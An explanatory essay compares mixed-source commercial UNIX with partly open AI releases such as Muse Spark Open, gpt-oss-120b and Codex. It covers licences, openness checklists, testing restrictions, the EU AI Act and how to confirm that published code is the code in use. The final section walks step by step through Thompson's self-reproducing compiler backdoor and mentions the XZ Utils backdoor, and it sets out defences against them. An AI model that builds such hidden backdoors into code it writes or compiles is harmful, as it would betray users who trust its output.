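# Partly open AI releases and the precedent of mixed-source proprietary UNIX

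## Mixed-source UNIX and partly open AI releases

A mixed-source system combines components whose source code is public with others whose source code the vendor withholds. Commercial versions of the UNIX operating system were the familiar example in the 1990s. Sun Microsystems, IBM and the Santa Cruz Operation (SCO) kept the core of their systems closed and supplied open tools to run on top of it. Many of those tools came from GNU, the project that Richard Stallman started in 1983 to write a free replacement for UNIX. AI developers now release their systems in parts too. Some publish the software around a model but withhold the model, while others publish the model but withhold its training data. Outsiders can check some of the vendor's claims and have to take the rest on trust, depending mostly on which parts the vendor has published.

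### Kernel, userland, source and binary

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie wrote UNIX at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and had a working system by 1970. Its kernel is the core program that allocates memory and processor time and handles disks and networks. The userland consists of the tools that run on top of the kernel (editors, compilers, the shell that reads typed commands) and the libraries those tools use. Userland programs make requests to the kernel through a defined set of system calls, so a customer could replace the vendor's compiler with a GNU one without changing the kernel.

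Programmers write both the kernel and userland as source code. A compiler turns the source into a binary, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read. Early UNIX users had both the source code and the binaries. According to Shreeharsh Kelkar's *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (2026), AT&T let university departments have the system for $150 to $800 and did not mind what they changed as long as the changes stayed inside their labs. Later AT&T sold UNIX commercially, and computer makers built their own versions on it. Most customers received these versions, such as Sun's Solaris, IBM's AIX and Hewlett-Packard's HP-UX, only as binaries.

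### Open tools on closed systems

An early collection, SCO Skunkware, goes back to a diskette of games that SCO released in 1983 for Xenix, its first UNIX. From 1993 SCO issued Skunkware on a series of CD-ROMs and ran a download area that grew to more than 1,200 packages. The programs came compiled and in the package format of SCO's own systems, so customers installed them much like any other component. Most carried open-source licences, though a few barred commercial use or required a fee for it.

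Sun was less consistent with Solaris. It sold Solaris as a closed product from 1992, and outside sites such as Sunfreeware supplied open-source programs compiled for it. In 2001 Sun itself released a preview of GNOME, an open-source desktop, for Solaris 8. In June 2005 it published most of the Solaris source code, including the kernel, as OpenSolaris. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and stopped the public updates to the kernel source, so Solaris 11 again has a closed kernel with open components around it. IBM never opened AIX, but from the early 2000s it offered the AIX Toolbox for Linux Applications, a collection of GNU and other open-source programs that IBM had compiled for AIX and packaged in RPM, the format used by Red Hat's Linux.

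Much of this software was under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which might have ruled out such mixtures. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a binary to make the complete source available. In version 2, "complete" covers every module the program contains, the interface definition files and the scripts that control compilation and installation. The GNU Emacs editor, when built on a commercial UNIX, would normally use the vendor's C library, the code through which most programs reach the kernel, and only the vendor had that source. A strict reading would have barred anyone from distributing GNU binaries for the machines that most GNU users owned.

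Stallman's remedy was the system-library exception. Under version 2 of the GPL, the source distributed with a program may omit anything that normally comes with the major components of the operating system it runs on, such as the compiler and kernel. The exception does not apply if "that component itself accompanies the executable". An outsider could therefore distribute Emacs for Solaris without the source of Solaris, but it was less clear that a vendor could ship a GPL program together with its own closed library. Putting the tools on a separate disc fit the wording better. Version 3, released in 2007, dropped this condition and instead defined which libraries qualify. Roughly, they must come packaged with a major component and serve only to let programs use it or to implement a standard interface for which public source exists.

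For any other library with incompatible terms, the program's author has to grant permission explicitly. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, has reported that its FAQ entry on incompatible libraries was the most referenced. GNU also made a concession in the other direction by allowing closed programs to link with its C library. *The GNU Library GPL*, a chapter on the GNU system, describes this as a strategic choice, since every proprietary system already had a C library and keeping closed programs from using GNU's would have gained little.

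This was in effect an agreement about which part of the system could be closed. Users received the source for everything that ran on top of the core and accepted that they could not read the core itself.

### The parts of an AI system

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presented Muse Spark Open on 15 October. The model has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and holding them takes two desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Inference code is the software that runs the trained model and produces its output. The harness is the software around the inference code that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory, in ordinary use or in a test. Evaluation tools are the tasks, scripts and scoring rules used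 to test the model. Training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learned its weights, and training code is the software that fitted the weights to that data.

Engineers who work on inference also use the word "kernel" for a small routine that runs on a graphics chip. This meaning is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system.

Two arrangements cover most partial releases. In arrangement A, the weights are closed and some code or tools are open. For example, OpenAI published the source of its command-line coding agent, Codex CLI, in 2025, but kept the models it was built to call on its own servers. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models closed but has published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting a model to outside tools and data through an application. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, writing in summer 2026, considers the protocol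 a win for modular design and notes that it has moved from Anthropic to a foundation under the Linux Foundation.

In arrangement B, which includes Muse Spark Open, the weights are open and the training data is closed. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the weights. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the inference routines and the code for further training that were released with them. Meta's announcement offers no training data, which is typical. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as a Swiss public consortium, mentioned by Mozilla, that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code together.

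| Part of an AI system | Nearest UNIX part | A: closed weights, open code or tools | B: open weights, closed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Kernel binary | Withheld | Published |
| Training data and training code | Kernel source and build scripts | Withheld | Data withheld, code sometimes published |
| Inference code | Program loader and runtime libraries | Mostly withheld | Usually published |
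| Harness | Shell and other userland tools | Often published | Often published |
| Evaluation tools | Conformance tests for the UNIX standard | Sometimes published | Sometimes published |

O'Reilly himself compares the harness to the UNIX shell, which he writes acted as a kind of harness that connected small tools to one another. The comparison in the last row is looser, because vendors used conformance tests to show that a system met a written standard, and there is no comparable standard for what a language model should do.

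The first row matters most for an outsider. A customer of Sun or IBM had no kernel source but had the kernel binary on their own disk, so they could keep an old copy, compare two copies, or watch one run. A customer of a closed-weight model has no copy and can only send requests to the vendor's servers. Arrangement A looks more like commercial UNIX because it has a closed core and open tools, but Arrangement B is closer to it in what the customer holds.

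The line between the open and closed parts is also less stable than it was in UNIX, where the system calls fixed it. O'Reilly cites the developer Drew Breunig's observation that each new version of the leading models moves more of the product's behaviour from layers that outsiders can edit into the weights. If that is right, outsiders will be able to learn less and less about the whole system's behaviour from an open harness, even if the vendor keeps publishing all of it.

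### Do weights resemble source or a binary?

The table puts weights beside the kernel binary, and some people would object. The blogger serendeep makes the same comparison in *The Open Source AI Lie* to criticize releasing weights without training data, which he or she likens to distributing a compiled binary and calling it open source. *Open-source communism*, a blog essay from July 2026, instead compares weights to a program's source code.

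The GPL offers a usable test by defining source as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". Weights meet this test fairly well, and better than a compiled kernel, which hardly anyone modifies by choice. Developers who want to change a model's behaviour seldom start again from the data. They train the existing weights further, and the code that PyTorch describes for Muse Spark Open is meant for this.

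For someone trying to read them, model weights are more like a binary than source code. A programmer with the source of a kernel can find the lines that check a password, but nobody can read a file of 816 billion numbers and find the rule by which the model refuses a request. When the training data is closed, releasing the weights also leaves questions about that data unanswered. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, lists some of them, including whether the data already contained the answers to a benchmark and how much of it was under copyright.

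The training data is also an imperfect stand-in for source. Anyone with the source and a suitable machine could routinely recompile a kernel, but repeating a large training run requires very expensive computing time and would probably not yield the same weights. Writers at Lawfare, a site on law and national security, think it misleading to apply the assumptions of open-source software wholesale to AI, and they use the term "open-access AI" for models such as Meta's earlier Llama. Their caution seems sensible, but for the narrow purpose of checking a vendor's claims, weights are much more like a binary than like source, because an outsider can run them, measure them and compare copies but can't tell from them how they were produced.

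### Why vendors withhold parts

UNIX vendors had licence income to protect. Until 2005 the fee for a Solaris licence depended on the number of users and the class of hardware, and a vendor that relies on such fees has little reason to give away the means of building the product. Their systems also contained code that belonged to other companies. When Sun announced in January 2000 that it would offer the source of Solaris 8, Wolley (2000), in *IBM on ‘Open Source’ Solaris*, asked Miles Barel, who ran UNIX marketing at IBM, about the plan. Barel guessed that buyers of the source would not get the whole system and could not compile a working one, because Sun had licensed some of the code from third parties. He was talking down a competitor's launch, but when Sun published most of Solaris five years later, a few pieces were still missing.

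Barel was vaguer about IBM's own decision. He said IBM had considered opening AIX and concluded that this would only confuse the market. Instead, IBM offered parts of the AIX code to the developers of Linux, the free UNIX-like kernel.

Competition is the most obvious reason AI developers keep models closed. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) describes closed models as a way for vendors to create scarcity they can sell, and quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Developers also fear that competitors will use distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Some developers give weights away for equally commercial reasons. NVIDIA sells more chips when more people run models, and IBM sells consulting. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) makes the older point that open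 source has always sat between the ideals of the free-software movement and the strategy of firms.

Copyright exposure is the most likely reason that AI developers keep their data closed. Marcus suspects that it partly explains why the big companies go no further than open weights. Sun was also constrained by other people's property, but it had licensed the third-party code and could say openly that it had no right to publish it. An AI developer that published its data might reveal unlicensed copying, so it has a reason not to explain even why the data is closed. The weights raise a separate legal question. RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to them, and if it doesn't, licences that rest on copyright have no legal basis.

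Concern about misuse is the reason for withholding a model that has no good UNIX parallel. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2 in 2019, citing spam and offensive output among other worries, and released the weights nine months later. Anthropic declined to make its Mythos model publicly available, saying that attackers could use it to find and exploit software flaws. RedMonk considers Anthropic's concern sincere and also notes the commercial incentive. It thinks that delays in publishing weights, which once came largely from safety reviews, are now much more likely to be commercial. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive applies, since either one would lead a company to withhold the same file.

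### Earlier uses of the UNIX comparison

Rickard has already compared Llama to UNIX in *Llama/Unix*, a short undated post. Rickard noted that both came out of large companies' research budgets and went to academics first, and asked what the Linux of Llama would be.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of the argument in a July 2024 open letter that accompanied the open-weight model Llama 3.1. He recalled that the big technology companies had each invested heavily in their own closed UNIX. Linux overtook these systems, at first because developers could modify it and it cost less, and later because it had become more advanced and more secure. He expected AI to develop in the same way.

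Meta has been less consistent since then. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. In spring 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, as a closed model. On 10 August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". The same day the company announced Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under what ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) called a "permissive" licence. Users can download and alter Glimmer but won't have all the ingredients that went into it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. Muse Spark Open followed in October, under Meta's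 own licence with limited commercial terms. Meta went from open to closed and back in a little over two years, whereas Solaris took about six to go from closed to open and back.

In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, peteridah, a former administrator of Sun systems, compares today's closed models to Solaris, AIX and HP-UX, and the open ones to Linux. He says the comparison is limited because Linux ran on cheap computers, whereas every use of a model needs chips and electricity, so open weights may shift power towards whoever owns the data centres. O'Reilly cares less about licences. He argues that UNIX flourished as a collaborative project while AT&T still held it under a proprietary licence, because its small parts fitted together through standard interfaces. He wants the same separation between model, harness and application.

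Kelkar is the most sceptical. He argues that the free-software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers, though nobody betrayed it. Researchers who now support open weights do so for different goals, and he thinks they need to decide whom they want to free. This is a fair warning about the word "open" in general, since someone who wants to modify a model may need quite different parts of it from someone who wants to audit it.

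### What there is to verify

These writers mostly use UNIX to argue about markets and control rather than the narrower matter of verification. Verifying a claim means establishing that it is true without relying on the vendor's word. Reading a vendor's test report, however detailed, does not count unless the reader can confirm the results some other way.

Vendors make four kinds of claim that an outsider might want to verify, and the Muse Spark Open release includes all four. An identity claim states which software or model someone is using. PyTorch calls the release Muse Spark 1.2, but Meta writes that the open version had extra safety training after the main training run, so the downloadable file may well differ from the model on Meta's servers. A performance claim states how well or how fast a system works. Meta calls this the most capable American open-weight model to date and reports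 that its new routines for graphics chips run between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast as before.

The claim that the model received extra safety training is a training claim, which concerns what went into the model and what the developer did with it. Safety claims concern what the model will refuse or fail to do, and how much harm it could cause. Meta reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework. Anyone with the right chips can download the weights and measure how fast the routines run, but the download contains no record of the safety training.

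## Listing which parts are open and on what terms

Outsiders can easily overlook what is missing from a large release. They can guard against this by listing the parts of a system before testing any of them, and noting which parts the vendor has published and which claims depend on each part. Sun made this fairly easy for OpenSolaris, because it used separate packages for the parts that outsiders could not build themselves.

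OpenSolaris' *OS/Net (ON) binaries for Buildable Source*, the notice that came with these packages, describes two of them. One held the "encumbered binaries", complete libraries, kernel modules and commands that fitted the published source but nobody could build from it. The other held signed cryptographic binaries. Sun had published the source for these, but anyone else who compiled it needed their own certificate and signing key for the binaries to work. Building the whole system required the source, both packages, a suitable compiler, and a machine running a build no more than two behind the one being compiled.

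Each package had its date and platform in its file name, and the closed binaries had a separate licence from the open-source code. Outsiders could unpack the closed package to see which files they had to trust without seeing the source, and developers later used that list to identify what they needed to replace. The notice gives no reason for closing each file beyond saying that it could not be built "for one reason or another". The cryptographic package is a warning for AI releases, because outsiders could read all of its source but still had to run Sun's copy.

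### What to record

An inventory of an AI release needs to record, for each component, whether the vendor has published it, in what version and under what licence, and which of the vendor's claims depend on it.

The version matters because two people can run what seems to be the same model and get different results. NVIDIA's *gpt-oss-120b*, a catalogue page for an open-weight model from OpenAI, gives the version as 1.0 and the date as 5 August 2025. Most of the model's weights are in a compressed format, and according to NVIDIA, OpenAI's reference inference code expands them all to 16 bits. Other inference code may handle the compressed weights differently, so the inventory should record the version of the inference code too. A checksum (a short number computed from a file's contents) identifies a downloadable file better than a version name does.

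Each component's licence needs checking separately. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had no licence. It also describes developers who fine-tune a restrictively licensed model and then release the result under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, without the right to do so. The licence on a download page may therefore be wrong, and an outsider should trace it back to the original model.

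Deciding which claims depend on each component takes the most thought. In 2025 Proton, a company known for private email, launched an AI assistant called Lumo and advertised its code as open source "so anyone can verify that it's private and secure". Proton said outsiders could also verify that it never trained on their data. Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, a database that rates models' openness, pointed out that Proton hadn't said which models Lumo used. The Index still listed Lumo's base model as undisclosed in August 2026. An app's source code can show what data the app sends to a company, but whether the company then trains on that data depends on its servers and training runs. The inventory should therefore list the claim about training beside those components, not beside the app.

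### How checklists treat training data

Several groups have published checklists for AI releases, and they disagree most about training data.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has the coarsest scheme, which sorts models into seven levels of access. At the four lowest levels the weights are closed, and outsiders have anything from no access to fine-tuning through the vendor's interface. Models at the fifth level have downloadable weights, and the top two levels add data and code, with or without restrictions on use. This is a reasonable summary for policymakers, but it gives each model a single level and doesn't cover the software around it. OpenAI could publish or withdraw the whole Codex harness without changing the level of its closed models.

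White and colleagues group 17 components into three classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the model's architecture and final weights, evaluation results and some documentation, including a data card that describes the training data. Class II adds the evaluation data and the code for training, inference and evaluation. Only Class I requires the training data, the code that prepared it and weights saved partway through training. White and colleagues write that Class III lacks the transparency needed to "confirm all claims made by the producer", while Class II gives users the means to test a producer's assertions. A developer that publishes all of its evaluation tools but no training code stays in Class III, so for an outsider who only wants to repeat an evaluation, the list of components is more useful than the class.

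The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024. The definition requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Developers must describe all the training data and say where others can get whatever is public or for sale, but they need not release all the data.

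The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains why its definition of open-source AI does not require developers to release all their training data. It sorts training data into data that developers can share freely, data that others can inspect while it stays online, data that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee, and data that nobody can lawfully share, such as medical records. The Initiative argues that requiring all of it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It also denies that training data is equivalent to source code. Volunteers who helped draft the definition thought that someone who wants to modify a model needs the code for training and data processing more than the data.

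That may be right about modification, but not about verification. When a developer describes private data without sharing it, outsiders have only the developer's word that the description is accurate. A release can therefore satisfy the whole definition and still leave claims about its training unverifiable.

Debian, a volunteer-run distribution of Linux, considered a stricter rule. In 2025 Mo Zhou, one of its developers, proposed that Debian's members vote to declare that models released under a free licence but without their training data do not meet its guidelines for free software, which require source code. He had earlier called such models "toxic candy". It was unclear which existing packages the rule would have removed, and he withdrew the proposal before a vote. Part of the difficulty was practical, because a distribution that requires training data has to store it and, ideally, be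 able to use it.

In an audit in August 2026, Mozilla marked sixteen releases "yes", "partial / gated" or "no" on a series of criteria and found that none had the data recipe. By this it presumably means the data information that the Open Source Initiative's AI definition requires. However, the ten criteria that Mozilla prints with the results come from the Initiative's older definition for software. Nine concern licence terms, such as free redistribution and no discrimination against fields of work, and the other requires source code. None mentions training data, so a model can do well on most of them and still lack the data recipe. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* similarly notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence that the Initiative has approved, but that this does not mean they meet its AI definition.

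Less prominent models do better. When volunteers tested the definition, five of the models they examined passed, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and an early version of OLMo from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components, had incompatible terms, or both.

### The Codex harness and a closed model

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is an example of arrangement A, with closed weights and open code. The *Open Source* page in its documentation is a partial inventory. It lists the command-line program, the software development kit, a set of reusable skills and the base environment for the cloud service as open. It marks the extension for code editors and the web version "Not open source". OpenAI licenses the main repository under Apache 2.0 and offers compiled binaries for macOS and Linux. At one count the repository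 had 5,523 commits, or recorded changes, so an inventory entry for "Codex CLI" should also give the release number and, for anyone who builds from source, the exact commit.

*Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026), an article by an OpenAI engineer, explains that the same harness powers the web, command-line, editor and desktop versions of Codex. InfoQ's *OpenAI Publishes Codex App Server Architecture for Unifying AI Agent Surfaces* (2026) adds that other companies' editors, including Apple's Xcode, connect through the same interface. In the web version, then, a closed application sits on top of an open harness, which calls a closed model. Commercial UNIX, by contrast, usually had one closed core with open tools above it.

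OpenAI's *Codex as a platform* promotes the harness partly by saying that developers can inspect the software between their application and the model. Two of its claims belong in different rows of the inventory. The first is that the harness enforces the user's sandbox and approval rules, which limit what the agent can do on a computer. This claim depends mainly on published code, which an outsider can read and test by trying to break the rules. The second is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's closed models, improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, when the system retained the model's earlier reasoning and compacted its context. This claim also depends on the model, so an outsider who repeats the comparison has to trust that OpenAI is still serving the same model under that name.

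### The contents of gpt-oss-120b

The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is an example of arrangement B. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the terms as Apache 2.0 plus a usage policy, so the licence entry needs to list both. The release includes the final weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), an implementation of the model's prompt format, and basic harnesses for browsing and running Python. The accompanying repository, OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, contains three versions of the inference code for different software and hardware.

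Anyone can check some claims about the model just by downloading the file that contains its weights. According to the model card, 114.71 billion of the model's 116.83 billion weights are in one type of layer, and OpenAI compressed most of the model's weights to 4.25 bits each. At that size, those layers take up about 56.8 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). The remaining 2.12 billion weights, at 16 bits each, add about 3.9 GiB. The total is 60.7 GiB, close to the 60.8 GiB that OpenAI reports.

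OpenAI describes the training data in one short paragraph, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It says it reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous biological material. NVIDIA's catalogue page lists the data collection and labelling methods as "Undisclosed". The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry has links for the weights but nothing under training data or training code. Under White and colleagues' scheme, the model could reach Class III at most, and perhaps only if the assessor accepted OpenAI's paragraph as a data card.

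A claim about an open-weight model can also depend on parts that the vendor did not release. To test whether attackers could make gpt-oss-120b dangerous by further training, OpenAI fine-tuned it for that purpose with its own training software. OpenAI reports that the result still did not reach the "High" threshold of its safety framework for biological and chemical risk or for cyber risk. Outsiders have the original weights but neither the fine-tuned version nor the software. They would refute the claim if they reached the threshold with their own methods, but a failed attempt would support it only weakly, because OpenAI's software may be better than theirs.

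| Part | Codex with a closed OpenAI model | gpt-oss-120b | Claims that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Final weights, version 1.0, under Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Size, abilities, refusals |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld, with a short description | Filtering, sources, absence of test answers |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld | How the developer trained the model, including for safety |
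| Inference code | Withheld | Three reference versions | Speed, memory use, accuracy of the running model |
| Harness | Command-line program and development kit under Apache 2.0; web version and editor extension withheld | Basic reference harnesses | Sandboxing, approvals, scores on tasks that need tools |
| Evaluation tools | Outside benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3, and internal tests | Public benchmarks and internal tests | Reported scores and safety thresholds |

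OLMo 3, also from Ai2, would have an entry in nearly every row. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, gave the OLMo family 89 out of 100 on its Openness Index, the highest score when the index launched in December 2025. It credited Ai2 with permissive terms for its weights, training data and code, but described gpt-oss as having "minimal disclosure" apart from its weights and licence.

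The extra parts allow experiments that are impossible with gpt-oss-120b. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted new information into OLMo's training data and observed how the model memorized or forgot it. They needed the full dataset and the weights saved during training. Such weights would also help outsiders check a claim like Meta's about extra safety training, since they could compare the model before and after that training.

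Scores such as 89 are convenient but can mislead someone interested in verification. According to Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*, the index awards up to three points on each of six scales, so 89 corresponds to 16 points out of 18. On the scale for access to the weights, a closed model offered through an unrestricted interface gets two points, and a downloadable model gets three. For many of the checks an outsider might want to make, the third point matters more than the first two.

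### Terms that limit testing

A component can be available under terms that forbid outsiders to examine it or to publish what they find. UNIX customers faced both restrictions. Sun's standard binary licence barred them from decompiling or reverse engineering the software, except where the law allowed it. A 1991 European directive limits such terms by letting anyone with the right to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works, even if a contract forbids it.

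Limits on publishing results came from the database companies whose products ran on these machines. In 1983 David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a benchmark on which Oracle's database did poorly. Oracle then added a clause to its licence that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission, and other vendors copied it. People still call this a DeWitt clause. Customers could still run tests in private, but readers of the published results could not know how many unflattering ones were left out.

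AI vendors have used both kinds of term. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited attempts to reverse engineer its models or discover their underlying components. Google Cloud has allowed customers to publish benchmark results only if the customers include everything needed to repeat the test and let Google test their own public products in return. The first condition is good for verification and much better than a DeWitt clause. White and colleagues also mention licences that forbid using a model's output to train other models, which could affect researchers training a classifier to detect changes in a model's answers.

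Customers of a closed-weight model are in a weaker position than Sun's customers were. European law gives the right to study a program to people who are allowed to use a copy, and these customers don't have one. The vendor can also end a customer's testing by closing an account it suspects of breaking the terms. In 2024, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety testing from legal action and account suspensions.

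Apache 2.0 contains none of these restrictions, so outsiders can take apart gpt-oss-120b or the Codex harness and publish whatever they find. But someone who measures how well the whole Codex agent works is also testing a closed model, and OpenAI's terms of service cover that part of the experiment. The inventory should therefore record the model's terms separately, even though the user installed only one program.

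### The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act normally requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts a provider from both duties if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information, and releases the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require separate permission above a certain number of users. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, note that the EU does not recognize Meta's Llama 2 as open source, although its weights are public.

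A provider does not have to publish training data for its model to qualify as open source under the law, so a model can qualify and still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition. The law does require providers of both open and closed models to publish a summary of their training data, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that meaningful summaries had yet to appear.

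The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In the model card for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI reports that training took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit format. That gives at most about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, and since chips rarely run at even half their peak in training, the true number was probably nearer 3 × 10^24. The model seems to fall below the threshold, but this relies on OpenAI's own count of chip-hours, which nobody can recover from the weights.

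### The dispute over open-washing

An exemption of this kind gives companies a reason to describe their models as open. Critics think companies already do so too freely, and usually call the practice open-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse argued in 2024 that companies use the word "open" while withholding information about training and fine-tuning data, and so evade scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny. They rated 40 text generators promoted as open, scoring each component separately on a three-level scale. They concluded that openness has several parts and comes in degrees, so a law that relies on one feature, such as the licence, is easy to exploit.

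David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West are more concerned with power. They accept that open models can offer transparency and allow reuse, but argue that these benefits do little to reduce a few large companies' control over the computing power, data and labour that AI needs. They also argue that companies use the language of openness to influence regulation. If they are right, most people cannot repeat the training even for a release as complete as OLMo 3, though they can still inspect what Ai2 did.

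The case for partial openness rests on what people can do with the parts they get. Bengio and colleagues write that open weights allow more researchers to evaluate a model and look for flaws, and let users keep sensitive data on their own devices. They add that nobody can recall weights after release. They treat this mainly as a danger, but it also lets auditors keep testing the same file after the vendor has moved on to other models. The Open Source Initiative, which has a strong interest in how the word "open" is used, calls open weights good because users can run and adapt a model without depending on one supplier, but objects that users cannot fully study the model.

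Smith and colleagues brought together people from several of these camps, and Widder and the writer of the Initiative's article were among the co-authors. They report that people still disagree about whether training data counts as source.

An outsider can often check a particular claim about a model without deciding whether the model counts as open. Suppose a hospital runs gpt-oss-120b on a computer with no network connection. It can be confident that the model is not sending patients' records to OpenAI, even without the training data. But if the hospital wants to know which medical texts the model learned from, the release includes almost no information about that.

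## Checking that the published code is the code in use

An inventory lists the files a vendor has published, but the vendor can run different code. It could add logging to the version on its own servers, or distribute a binary compiled from different source. Reading the published source would reveal neither. An outsider first has to confirm that a binary was built from that source, and then that the machine handling their requests runs that binary.

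### A backdoor with no trace in the source

Ken Thompson, who co-created UNIX, showed that a program's binary can contain information missing from its source. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), starts with a harmless example from the C compiler, which is itself written in C, with each new version compiled by an older binary. C programmers write "\v" for the vertical tab character, whose numeric code is 11. To add "\v" to the compiler, a programmer has to write the number 11 in its source once. After compiling that version, they can replace the 11 with "\v", because the new binary already translates it correctly. The number then no longer appears in the source, but every later binary still contains it.

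Thompson used the same inheritance to attack the UNIX login command:

1. He added code to the compiler that recognized the source of the login command and deliberately miscompiled it. The resulting login program accepted the user's password and also one that Thompson knew.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second piece of code. It recognized the source of the compiler itself and inserted both pieces into the new binary. To do this it had to reproduce its own text, which is a well-known programming puzzle.
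3. He compiled the altered source once and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both pieces from the source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the official binary got a compiler that still contained them, and that compiler put the backdoor into login.

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He had read about the possibility of such an attack in an Air Force critique of Multics, an earlier operating system. The attack also works in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode (the instructions built into the chip), and he expected it to be harder to detect at lower levels. The blog post *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* shows that the attack was practical by demonstrating it with his code.

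### Diverse double-compiling and reproducible builds

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) sets out a way to detect this attack. It requires a suspect compiler binary, A, the source A supposedly came from, and a second compiler, T, from a different origin. Compiling A's source with T produces a new compiler, B1. B1's machine code will differ from A's because T translates programs in its own way, but B1 should behave as the source prescribes. Compiling the same source with B1 then produces another compiler, B2.

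If A has not been tampered with, A and B1 are two versions of the same program and must produce the same output from the same input. A came from compiling its own source with itself, so B2 should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's trap, B2 will lack it, so the two files will differ.

The check works only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input and T doesn't contain the same trap. It still works if T is untrustworthy in other ways or its source is closed, so mixed-source UNIX suited the method fairly well. A Solaris customer could have used Sun's closed compiler to check a GNU one, since anyone is unlikely to have planted matching traps in both. A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source, which makes the source worth reading, but it doesn't rule out flaws in the source itself.

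Reproducible builds apply the same bit-for-bit comparison to ordinary programs. Two people who compile the same source often get different files, because their tools record the build time or directory name, or process files in a different order. Debian's developers have worked since 2013 to remove such differences. Once a build is reproducible, anyone can recompile the source and compare the result with the vendor's binary. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that most users don't have to, because one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted binary.

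Reproducible builds don't stop Thompson's attack by themselves. If everyone uses the same compromised compiler, they will all get the same compromised binary, so someone also has to check the compiler. People also need to build from the right source code. In 2024 an attacker put part of a backdoor into the release archives of XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, but left that part out of its public repository.

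Neither method worked for a closed UNIX kernel, because customers had no source to compile. They don't work for a model's weights either, because training runs are rarely repeatable.

### The user's machine and the vendor's servers

A UNIX customer who distrusted someone else's binary of an open tool could avoid the comparison by compiling the source themselves and running that copy. Users can do the same with a client-side AI harness such as the command-line version of Codex. What they learn about sandboxing from its source then applies to the program on their disk, though they still have to trust their compiler.

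Inference code on a remote server is harder to check. Even if a vendor published every line of it, customers couldn't inspect the machine that receives their prompts. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 article that introduced the service of that name, said that even if a cloud AI service ran only open-source software, a phone or browser had no widely available way to confirm that the software was unmodified. A new version could start logging users' data without any outside researcher noticing.

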